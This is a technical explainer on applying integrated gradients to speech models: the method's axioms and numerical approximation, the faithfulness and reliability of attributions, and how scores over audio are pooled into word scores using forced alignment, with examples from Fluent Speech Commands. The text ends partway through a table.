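# Integrated gradients for speech models: attributing predictions to spoken words, and how far the results can be trusted

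## What does it mean to attribute a speech model's prediction to words?

A feature attribution method takes one input and one output of a machine learning model and gives each part of the input a number, its attribution, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. The parts are usually pixels in a photograph, and words or pieces of words in a text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), which adds up a model's gradients along a path from an "empty" input to the real one. The paper tried IG on image, text and chemistry models, and other researchers have since applied it to speech models. The parts of a speech model's input are very short slices of sound, but people usually want to know how much each word contributed.

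The spoken command "Turn up the bedroom heat" comes from Fluent Speech Commands, a public dataset of 30,043 recorded requests to a smart home or voice assistant. Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues released it in *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2019). Each recording is labelled with an action, an object and a location, so a model for this task makes three predictions at once. For this command, the correct predictions are *increase*, *heat* and *bedroom*. Which words in the recording produced each prediction?

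The model may work differently from an English speaker, who would say that "turn up" gave the action, "heat" the object and "bedroom" the location. Older systems for such tasks first transcribe the speech and then pass the text to a second model, so an investigator can at least read the transcript. Lugosch and colleagues trained end-to-end models, which go from audio to labels without a transcript. They count this as a strength because such a model can use prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech), which a transcript leaves out. However, the system then contains no list of words to inspect.

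### How sound reaches a model

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called a waveform. Each number, or sample, gives the signal's amplitude at one instant, and speech models commonly work with 16,000 samples a second. A spectrogram represents the same sound by dividing the recording into short windows, usually called frames, and listing how much energy each frame has in each band of frequencies. Different speech sounds produce visibly different patterns in a spectrogram.

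The choice between these forms limits what an explanation can show. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explainability for Speech Models* that explanations based on waveforms cover only time, so they can locate the important moment but not the important frequencies.

wav2vec 2.0, a model from Facebook AI, takes the waveform directly. As Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, describe it, seven convolutional layers slide along the samples and produce one vector (a list of numbers) about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of audio. These vectors are learned embeddings, which means that training, and not an engineer, settles what their entries stand for. A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then mixes the vectors so that each comes to carry information from the whole recording. The model learns first from unlabelled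 speech and afterwards from a smaller labelled set for the task at hand.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The model's input is a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds over 25-millisecond windows. Its encoder processes the sound in 20-millisecond steps, and its decoder writes out the text piece by piece.

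Speech language models join a speech encoder to a large language model, so that a user can ask questions about a recording or give instructions aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which an adapter converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take in. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (Park, Li and Qiu, 2026) reports that such models, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, use 750 to 1,500 audio tokens for a minute of speech, or one every 40 to 80 milliseconds.

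The recordings in Fluent Speech Commands last about 2.3 seconds on average. For a command of that length, simple arithmetic gives these sizes:

| Form of the input | Steps in time | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, 16,000 samples a second | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Spectrogram with Whisper's settings | 228 | 18,000 |
| wav2vec 2.0 embeddings before the Transformer, 512 entries each | 112 | 57,000 |

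The command itself has five words.

### Scores and gradients

An attribution explains one output of the model, so the first step is to choose that output. A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, for every possible label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attributing a label's probability can give a different result from attributing its logit. Suppose the logits for *increase*, *decrease* and *activate* are 4, 2 and 1, which makes the probability of *increase* 0.84. Suppose also that a sound in the recording lowers the logit of *decrease* from 2 to 0 and changes no other logit. The probability of *increase* rises to 0.94, but its logit is still 4, so the sound gets some credit if we attribute the probability and none if we attribute the logit.

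Models that write text have no short list of labels, so researchers explain one piece of generated text at a time, given everything the model has already written. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of each token that Whisper transcribes. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) splits the logit of a caption word such as "baby" into contributions from video, audio and text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, instead compares the probability of a word's masculine form with that of its feminine form, which separates the choice of gender from everything else that makes the word likely.

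Once an output score is chosen, its gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score changes when that number alone rises by a tiny amount. This sensitivity differs from the input's contribution to the score, as a linear model shows. Suppose the score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so the score is six times as sensitive to *a*, but *a* adds 3 to the score and *b* adds 5. Each contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the input's value. Sundararajan and colleagues start from this practice for linear models and treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart to the coefficient.

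In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the gradient changes from one input to the next. A contribution also needs a point of comparison, because attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. For an input *x* with *n* numbers and a baseline *x′*, an attribution is a list (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in which *a*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to the output. A contribution is negative when that part of the input lowers the output.

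### Why speech is harder than text

A text model receives its input as words or pieces of words, so IG returns a short list of scores whose meanings are obvious, such as the five for "Turn up the bedroom heat". Arora and colleagues describe speech as "a continuous waveform with no obvious tokenization". For the waveform of the same command, IG returns about 36,000 scores, none of which marks where "bedroom" begins.

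The word boundaries have to come from outside the model. Forced alignment uses a recording and its transcript to find the start and end time of every word automatically. The most widely used tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner, according to *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026). *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), a comparison of alignment methods, explains that the aligner places boundaries to the nearest 10 milliseconds. Researchers can then combine the scores between a word's boundaries into one score for that word.

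Other difficulties remain after pooling. A vowel lasting a tenth of a second takes up 1,600 samples, and because neighbouring samples carry nearly the same information, none of them matters much alone. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, suspect that this redundancy makes the gradients for individual inputs very small and noisy.

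A vector's position inside the network also may not show which word its information came from. After the Transformer in wav2vec 2.0 mixes information across positions, the vector at "heat" may hold information from "bedroom". Cascone and colleagues state the same limit for their own method, which credits the position where the model reads a piece of information, even if the information came from somewhere else. The embeddings before the Transformer are less prone to this problem because each depends on only 25 milliseconds of sound.

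Words may also be the wrong unit for attribution. Fucci and colleagues compare "You got the joke right" with "You got the joke, right?", which have the same words but differ in meaning because of a pause and a change in intonation. They add that nobody has established whether speech recognisers rely on stretches of sound shorter or longer than a word.

Even when a prediction clearly depends on one word, that word's score doesn't show what about the word mattered. Lugosch and colleagues describe a model whose training commands contained "bedroom" and "washroom" but never "bathroom". Given "bathroom", it predicts *bedroom* because the two words sound alike, even though "washroom" has the right meaning. A high score on "bathroom" would be correct here, but it would look the same as the score from a model that had learned what the word means.

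### Faithful, plausible, reliable

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, produced word scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" with a wav2vec 2.0 model that got all three labels right. They did not use IG. They silenced the audio of words and recorded how the probability of each predicted label changed, an approach that goes by the name of perturbation. A higher score means that the word did more to support the label:

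| Prediction | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action: *increase* | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| object: *heat* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| location: *bedroom* | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The top word in each row is the one a person would pick, but some other scores are odd. "The" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, and "heat" has a sizeable score for the location. The table alone doesn't show whether these scores reflect how the model behaves or are side effects of removing parts of the recording.

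Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A plausible explanation can be completely unfaithful. Suppose every request about heating in a training set concerns the bedroom. A model could learn to predict *bedroom* whenever the word "heat" occurs and to ignore the word "bedroom", so it would also predict *bedroom* for "Turn up the kitchen heat". If an attribution method gave "bedroom" the top score for the location, people would find the result convincing, but it would be false. Such an explanation does more harm than an odd-looking one because it hides the defect that someone might have used it to find.

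For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who needs the explanation does not already understand the model, so they can only compare the explanation with their own expectations. When Pastor and colleagues asked 35 people with a background in machine learning to rate their word scores, the English examples averaged 3.13 out of 4. These ratings are good evidence that the scores are plausible but no evidence that they are faithful, which Pastor and colleagues tested separately.

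Attributions can also help users without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

Attributions are not necessarily faithful just because they add up to the model's output. Cascone and colleagues say this about their own attributions, which add up to the model's logit with an average error of 0.041 across 74,771 generated tokens. IG has a similar property. Ranjan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that IG and other general-purpose methods may produce scores for speech that only correlate with the output and don't identify its causes.

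Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

Reliability is a separate property. Shen and colleagues borrow the term from psychological measurement, where an instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions. They contrast it with validity, which in this field is largely the same as faithfulness. Suppose, as a second invented example, that a method ignores the model and scores each word by how long it lasts. Its scores will be identical across two runs on the same recording, or across ten retrained copies of the model. If "bedroom" is the longest word in the command, it will rank first for the location, where that looks sensible, and also for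 the action and the object, where it does not. These scores are perfectly reliable but contain no information about the model. Poor reliability is more informative, because if two runs on one unchanged model and one recording rank different words first, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

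## How does integrated gradients compute its scores?

Multiplying each input by its gradient works for a linear model, but in a deep network it can give a score of zero to an input that clearly changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

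*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Only *x* can have caused this increase in the output, but the function is flat at *x* = 2, so its gradient there is 0 and the score is 2 × 0 = 0.

This flattening is usually called saturation, and it also affects classifiers that are nearly certain of a label. The gradient of a label's probability *p* with respect to its logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. If a speech model gives *bedroom* a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that probability shrinks for every part of the recording, including the word that raised it.

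### The formula

The gradient of *f* is 0 at the input but 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the missing information lies on the way from the baseline to the input. IG collects it by adding up the gradients along the straight line between the two. The score of the *i*-th number in the input is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here *F* is the model output to explain, *x* is the input and *x′* is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks a position on the line between them. The point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*) is the baseline when α = 0 and the input when α = 1. If the input is a waveform and the baseline is all zeros, the point at α = 0.5 is the same recording at half its amplitude. The expression in square brackets is the gradient for *x*ᵢ at the point given by α, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its average over the line. The factor in front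 of the integral is the difference between *x*ᵢ and its baseline value.

A score is therefore the change in an input multiplied by the output's average gradient with respect to that input along the line. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. The input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. For a linear model, the average gradients are the coefficients, so with a baseline of zero, IG gives the same contributions as the simpler recipe of multiplying each coefficient by its input.

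Because the method multiplies by the difference between each input value and its baseline, an input that equals its baseline always gets a score of 0, however the model uses it. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) give the example of a picture of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no credit for the label if the baseline is a black image. The choice of baseline matters just as much for sound.

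### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the proof in a few lines. Let *g*(α) be the model's output at position α on the line, so that *g*(0) = *F*(*x′*) and *g*(1) = *F*(*x*). As α increases, every input number moves at once, each at its own constant speed *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

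*g′*(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

with each gradient taken at position α. The fundamental theorem says that integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, *g*(1) − *g*(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one IG score for each input. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*)

Suppose a model gives *bedroom* a probability of 0.95 for the recording and 0.10 for silence. The scores of the 36,000 samples then sum to the difference, 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the recording.

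The proof needs a reasonably smooth function, but a ReLU has a corner at 0. The 2017 paper assumed that *F* is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, argue that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, yet its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0.

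Their proof adds two conditions. The output may change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, which rules out the staircase, and the function must have a gradient at almost every point on the line itself. The second condition fails for max(*a*, *b*) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function has a corner at every point on that line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) also point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG has no value there. This requires an exact tie along the whole line, which should be unusual in recorded speech.

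### A worked example

Let *F*(*a*, *b*) = *a* × *b*², with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the scores for *a* and *b* must add up to 1.

The gradient is *b*² with respect to *a* and 2*ab* with respect to *b*. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so these gradients become α² and 2α². Their integrals from 0 to 1 are 1/3 and 2/3. Both inputs change by 1, so the scores are also 1/3 and 2/3.

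The input *b* gets twice as much credit because the function multiplies by it twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show more generally that when the output is a product of powers of the inputs and the baseline is zero, IG divides the total in proportion to the exponents.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at this formula by listing properties that any attribution method should have, which they call axioms, and looking for a method that has them. They chose this approach over experiments because, when an attribution looked wrong, no test they could think of showed whether the fault lay with the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural inputs that the test had created.

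| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. |
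| Completeness | The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

Multiplying the gradient by the input violates sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example showed. IG satisfies it because any feature at its baseline value scores 0, so by completeness, the score of the one feature that differs must equal the whole difference in output. IG also satisfies sensitivity (b) because the gradient for an irrelevant feature is 0 at every point on the line.

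Implementation invariance rules out some older methods, such as DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(*a*) − 1 − ReLU(*b*))
- ReLU(ReLU(*a* − 1) − ReLU(*b*))

The two networks have the same output for every *a* and *b*. With the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, IG gives 1.5 to *a* and −0.5 to *b* in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the top network but 2 and −1 for the bottom one. The axiom doesn't guarantee stable results across training runs, because two copies of a speech model trained from different random starting points almost never compute exactly the same function.

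To find out why a speech classifier ranked *increase* above *decrease*, an investigator can apply integrated gradients to the difference between the two logits. Because the method is linear, the resulting scores equal the scores for *increase* minus those for *decrease*.

### Is IG the only method that satisfies them?

The straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. Integrating the gradients along any other route also gives a set of scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues call all of these procedures path methods. Every path method satisfies completeness because the scores' total depends only on the two ends of the route, but how that total is divided depends on the route itself.

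In the example *a* × *b*², if *a* rises from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 0, the output remains 0, so *a* gets no credit. Raising *b* afterwards takes the output from 0 to 1, so *b* gets all the credit. In the opposite order, *a* gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1/2. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the features could change.

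Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then argued for IG on the grounds that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry. This uniqueness theorem compares IG with other single paths and does not cover averages over several paths. They acknowledged that the Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms.

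IG and the Shapley value can disagree sharply. For the function min(*a*, *b*) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, IG gives the whole output to *a*, because *a* is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. The 2017 paper calls it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". It objects more firmly to the amount of computation the Shapley value needs. Going through *n* features in one order takes *n* runs of the model, or 36,000 for a short waveform, and there are *n*! orders. IG needs far fewer runs because a single gradient computation covers all the features.

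Later work found errors in both steps. The claim about path methods rests on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project among its users. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can go down as an input goes up, and its scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is therefore false as stated, because routes that double back also satisfy the four axioms. They repair it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls on any route that moves each feature steadily from its baseline value to its input value. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over routes that never double back.

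The claim about symmetry also fails, because the axiom applies only to two features that have the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it preserves symmetry without being IG. They admit that their path is artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by also requiring that scores not depend on the units of the input, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only IG meets this requirement and preserves symmetry. Three more of their theorems single out IG among broader classes of methods, each with its own additional axioms. One of these axioms requires scores to be proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum. They concede that this axiom suits cost sharing better than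 explaining models, and they think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method". IG is the only method that satisfies several precise sets of requirements, but someone who wants to explain a speech model need not accept those requirements as the right ones.

### From the integral to a sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real speech model, so software replaces it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues take *m* equally spaced points on the line, ending at the input, and average the gradients there:

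IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂*F*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

With four steps, the points in the *a* × *b*² example lie at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradients for *a* are the squares of these numbers, and their average is 0.469, well above the exact 0.333. The sum is too high because the gradient grows along the line and the formula uses its value at the far end of each step. More steps reduce the error:

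| Steps | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 200% |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 1.406 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.359 | 0.718 | 1.076 | 7.6% |
| 50 | 0.343 | 0.687 | 1.030 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.335 | 0.670 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| Exact | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey note that using a single step with a baseline of zero is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. In the ReLU example, one step would again give the false score of 0.

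Completeness makes it possible to detect such errors without knowing the exact scores, because the scores should sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. In the example, the scores from four steps sum to 1.41 instead of 1, so four steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise adding steps whenever the sum doesn't match the difference in outputs. The example needs 31 steps to come within 5%.

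The number of steps needed depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the line. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of the formula above. The bound is proportional to how fast the gradient can change, and it halves when the number of steps doubles. Better placement of the points also reduces the error. Captum's widely used implementation, described on its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*, takes 50 steps by default and applies the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points unevenly. This rule gives the exact scores for *a* × *b*² with only two points, but it helps less in a network full of ReLUs, because the gradients jump. Captum can also return the gap between the two sums as the "convergence delta".

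Large models often need more steps than the original advice suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 on language models and chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), which also studied language models, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

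Individual scores can be wrong even when the sums match perfectly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the check equals the numerical error in the total, and errors in separate scores can cancel within that total. For example, suppose *F*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*² − *a*²*b*, with the same input and baseline as before. The exact scores are −1/3 and 1/3. Four steps give −0.469 and 0.469, both 41% too large in magnitude, but they still sum to exactly 0, the correct total.

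Real networks behave similarly. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses an integral of this kind to divide an image model's output among 16,384 paths through the network. The error in the total was below 1% even with the fewest steps tried, but the list of top-scoring paths needed more steps to become stable. For the vast majority of images, the list at 64 steps shared over 90% of its entries with the list at 512 steps.

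A better test of the ranking is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's climate and weather systems, reports this comparison alongside the completeness gap. The word scores for a spoken command should pass both tests before anyone interprets them.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine which inputs may receive credit and what the credits must add up to. Sundararajan and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between input features or the logic the network uses.

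IG can give the same scores to functions that combine their inputs differently. The running example, *a* × *b*², and the function *a*/3 + 2*b*/3 both output 1 for the input (1, 1). With a baseline of zero, IG scores *a* at 1/3 and *b* at 2/3 in both. But setting *a* back to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the sum only to 2/3. Similarly, one speech model might predict *increase* only when it detects both "turn" and "up", while another might add separate evidence from each word. IG could still give each word the same score in both models.

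Completeness contributes to the problem. In the product, removing either input lowers the output by 1, but completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1, so they cannot both equal 1.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee extended IG to interactions between features with a method called Integrated Hessians. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the method uses second derivatives to score pairs of features, and the scores again add up to the change in output. Applied directly to a waveform of 36,000 samples, it would produce about 1.3 billion scores.

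## How do scores on audio become scores on words?

After running IG on the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", a researcher has thousands of small scores and wants five. Getting there takes five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain.
2. Choose the form of the sound, or the layer of the model, that will receive the scores.
3. Run IG.
4. Align the transcript with the recording to find when each word starts and ends.
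5. Pool the scores between each word's start and end.

Shen (2025) works through these steps in *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution*, a code notebook for a tutorial at Interspeech 2025, a speech research conference. The notebook uses Captum to compute IG for 100 test recordings from Fluent Speech Commands, with a wav2vec 2.0 model from the reliability study by Shen and colleagues. Most of the steps involve choices that can change which word ranks first.

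### Choosing the output

The notebook's model has three classifiers on top of one shared network, which choose among 6 actions, 14 objects and 4 locations respectively. A wrapper selects one classifier, so each run explains one prediction. A recording of "Turn the bedroom heat down" therefore has three sets of word scores, one for each of the predictions *decrease*, *heat* and *bedroom*.

For a model that writes text, the usual target is the log-probability of a token. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, compute it by teacher forcing, which means giving the model a fixed transcript and reading off the probability of each token in turn. A word may consist of several tokens. If a model writes "bedroom" as "bed" and "room", the word's log-probability is that of "bed" plus that of "room" given "bed". Because IG is linear, the scores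 for the two tokens add up to the scores for the whole word.

Each word that a transcription model writes has its own scores over the whole recording, so a five-word command has 25 word scores, one for each pair of written and spoken words. For example, the sound of "bedroom" can account for part of the probability of the written word "heat".

### Choosing where to attribute

The notebook offers three places for the scores: the waveform, a spectrogram, and the embeddings that come out of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers.

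wav2vec 2.0 takes a waveform, so a spectrogram is not naturally one of its inputs. Shen and colleagues solve this by placing an inverse Fourier transform in front of the model. A Fourier transform splits each short window of sound into its frequencies, and the inverse rebuilds the waveform from them. The extended model takes a spectrogram, rebuilds the sound and then processes it as before, while the chain rule carries the gradient back through the extra step. The windows advance by 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, to match the model's own frames. Whisper doesn't need this addition because its input is already a spectrogram. Fucci and colleagues criticise earlier work for explaining such models through the waveform, since this leaves out the frequencies that the model received.

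Scoring a spectrogram instead of the waveform shows which frequencies mattered, but it may change the word scores less than expected. If the phases (the timing of each frequency's wave) stay fixed, the inverse transform is linear, so the straight line from silence to the spectrogram produces the same series of sounds as the straight line from silence to the waveform. The total credit is the same, and only its division among the inputs differs. The convolutional layers, however, are not linear, so a point halfway between the embeddings of silence and those of the recording may not correspond to any sound.

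The waveform has a drawback in this model. After the first convolution, a normalisation step rescales each channel to a standard spread over the whole recording. Halving the volume of an ordinary recording should therefore make little difference to the later layers, and much of the change in output should happen close to silence. Evenly spaced steps would mostly miss this part of the line, so the completeness check is especially important. The convolutional embeddings come after the normalisation and largely avoid the problem.

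Researchers can also attribute to deeper layers, but each vector there may already hold information from other words. In the notebook's model, this mixing starts just before the first Transformer layer, with a convolution that spans 128 frames, or 2.56 seconds, longer than the average command in the dataset. The mixing is less of a problem for scores on the sound or the convolutional embeddings, because the gradient traces the information back to where it entered.

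Some encoders also shift information in time. Zeyer and colleagues computed ordinary gradients, rather than integrated gradients, at several depths of a streaming speech recogniser, which transcribes while the speaker is still talking. The gradients placed words 80 milliseconds too early on average at the input and 274 milliseconds too late at the encoder's output. But in Whisper-large-v3, the timing error fell from 53 milliseconds at the input to 39 milliseconds three-quarters of the way through the encoder. A deep layer can therefore preserve the timing of words, but researchers have to check this for each model.

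*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses perturbation to compute two maps for every generated token. One shows which parts of the spectrogram affected the token, and the other shows which positions in the encoder's output did.

At the embedding layer, each frame has 512 scores, which must be combined into one. Shen and colleagues add them up. The notebook's code takes their mean instead, although a comment describes a sum. This divides every frame's score by 512, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. A change of 0.85 would appear as a total of 0.0017.

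Running IG at the chosen layer is simple but can be slow. Each step needs one gradient per label for a classifier, or one per token for a transcription model. Zeyer and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds of computing per second of speech for single gradients with Whisper-large-v3. At that rate, IG with 50 steps would take about 15 seconds per second of speech.

### Finding the words in the recording

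The Montreal Forced Aligner uses a pronunciation dictionary to turn the transcript into a sequence of speech sounds. It then finds the most likely way to divide the recording among those sounds and silence. Every 10-millisecond slice belongs to a sound or to silence, so in connected speech one word ends where the next begins.

WhisperX can start from a recording that has no transcript. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a wav2vec 2.0 model then locates each character in the audio. This second model was trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which rewards the right characters in the right order, regardless of their exact timing. At each frame, the model outputs either a character or a "blank", and it typically gives each character only one or two frames.

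Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, measured the consequences in another CTC aligner. In a typical word, 67% of the frames were blank. The first character appeared 33 milliseconds after the word's true start, and the last one finished 26 milliseconds before its true end. Zolkepli also compared several aligners with hand-corrected boundaries on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences:

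| Aligner | Mean error | Boundaries within 20 ms | Typical error at word start | Typical error at word end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 19.1 ms | 68.2% | 3 ms early | 2 ms late |
| WhisperX | 46.9 ms | 29.5% | 60 ms late | 1 ms late |
| stable-ts, which reads times from Whisper's attention | 77.5 ms | 20.6% | 22 ms early | 51 ms early |

A delay of 60 milliseconds is three frames. If "up" lasts five frames, WhisperX would typically assign only two of them to "up" and either assign the other three to "turn" or treat them as a pause.

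On TIMIT, *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* reports a mean timing error of 110 milliseconds for WhisperX, while *Tradition or Innovation* reports 34. The first compares the starts of words and the second compares their ends, and pooling scores by word depends on both. Zolkepli's results suggest that this difference in method explains part of the gap, because WhisperX is much better at locating ends than starts.

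Alignment may also drift on long recordings. *Tradition or Innovation* suggests this as the reason that WhisperX had a median error of 30 milliseconds but a mean error of 11.7 seconds on Buckeye, a collection of recorded interviews.

Even careful human labels of word boundaries are uncertain by about a frame. Zolkepli cites a comparison in which four Buckeye transcribers agreed exactly on 43% of word boundaries and differed by 26 milliseconds on average. A difference of that size matters much more for a short word such as "the" than for a longer one such as "bedroom".

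Converting times to frames adds a little more error. The notebook's plotting code multiplies each time in seconds by 16,000 to get a sample number, divides by 320 and rounds down. A word that lasts from 0.93 to 1.31 seconds runs from frame 46 to frame 65, although the exact values are 46.5 and 65.5.

All of this assumes a correct transcript. According to the 2026 paper on the Montreal Forced Aligner, a small mistake such as a missing word often affects the alignment only locally but can sometimes ruin it. *FuseAlign* (2026) points out that the standard tests use transcripts that match the audio, so they don't show how speech recognition errors affect the results.

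A wrong word in the transcript can mislead readers even when the word boundaries are right. If someone says "bedroom" and the automatic transcript has "bathroom", the correct score for that stretch of audio appears under the wrong word, and the model seems to predict *bedroom* from "bathroom". A reader could easily believe this, because Lugosch and colleagues found a model that did make that mistake.

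### Pooling decides the ranking

Suppose an invented recording of the command lasts 1.5 seconds and the model's output is 0.85 higher for the recording than for the baseline. For simplicity, all frames within a word have the same score:

| Segment | Frames | Score per frame | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn | 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| up | 5 | 0.060 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| the | 5 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
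| bedroom | 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| heat | 15 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| pauses | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

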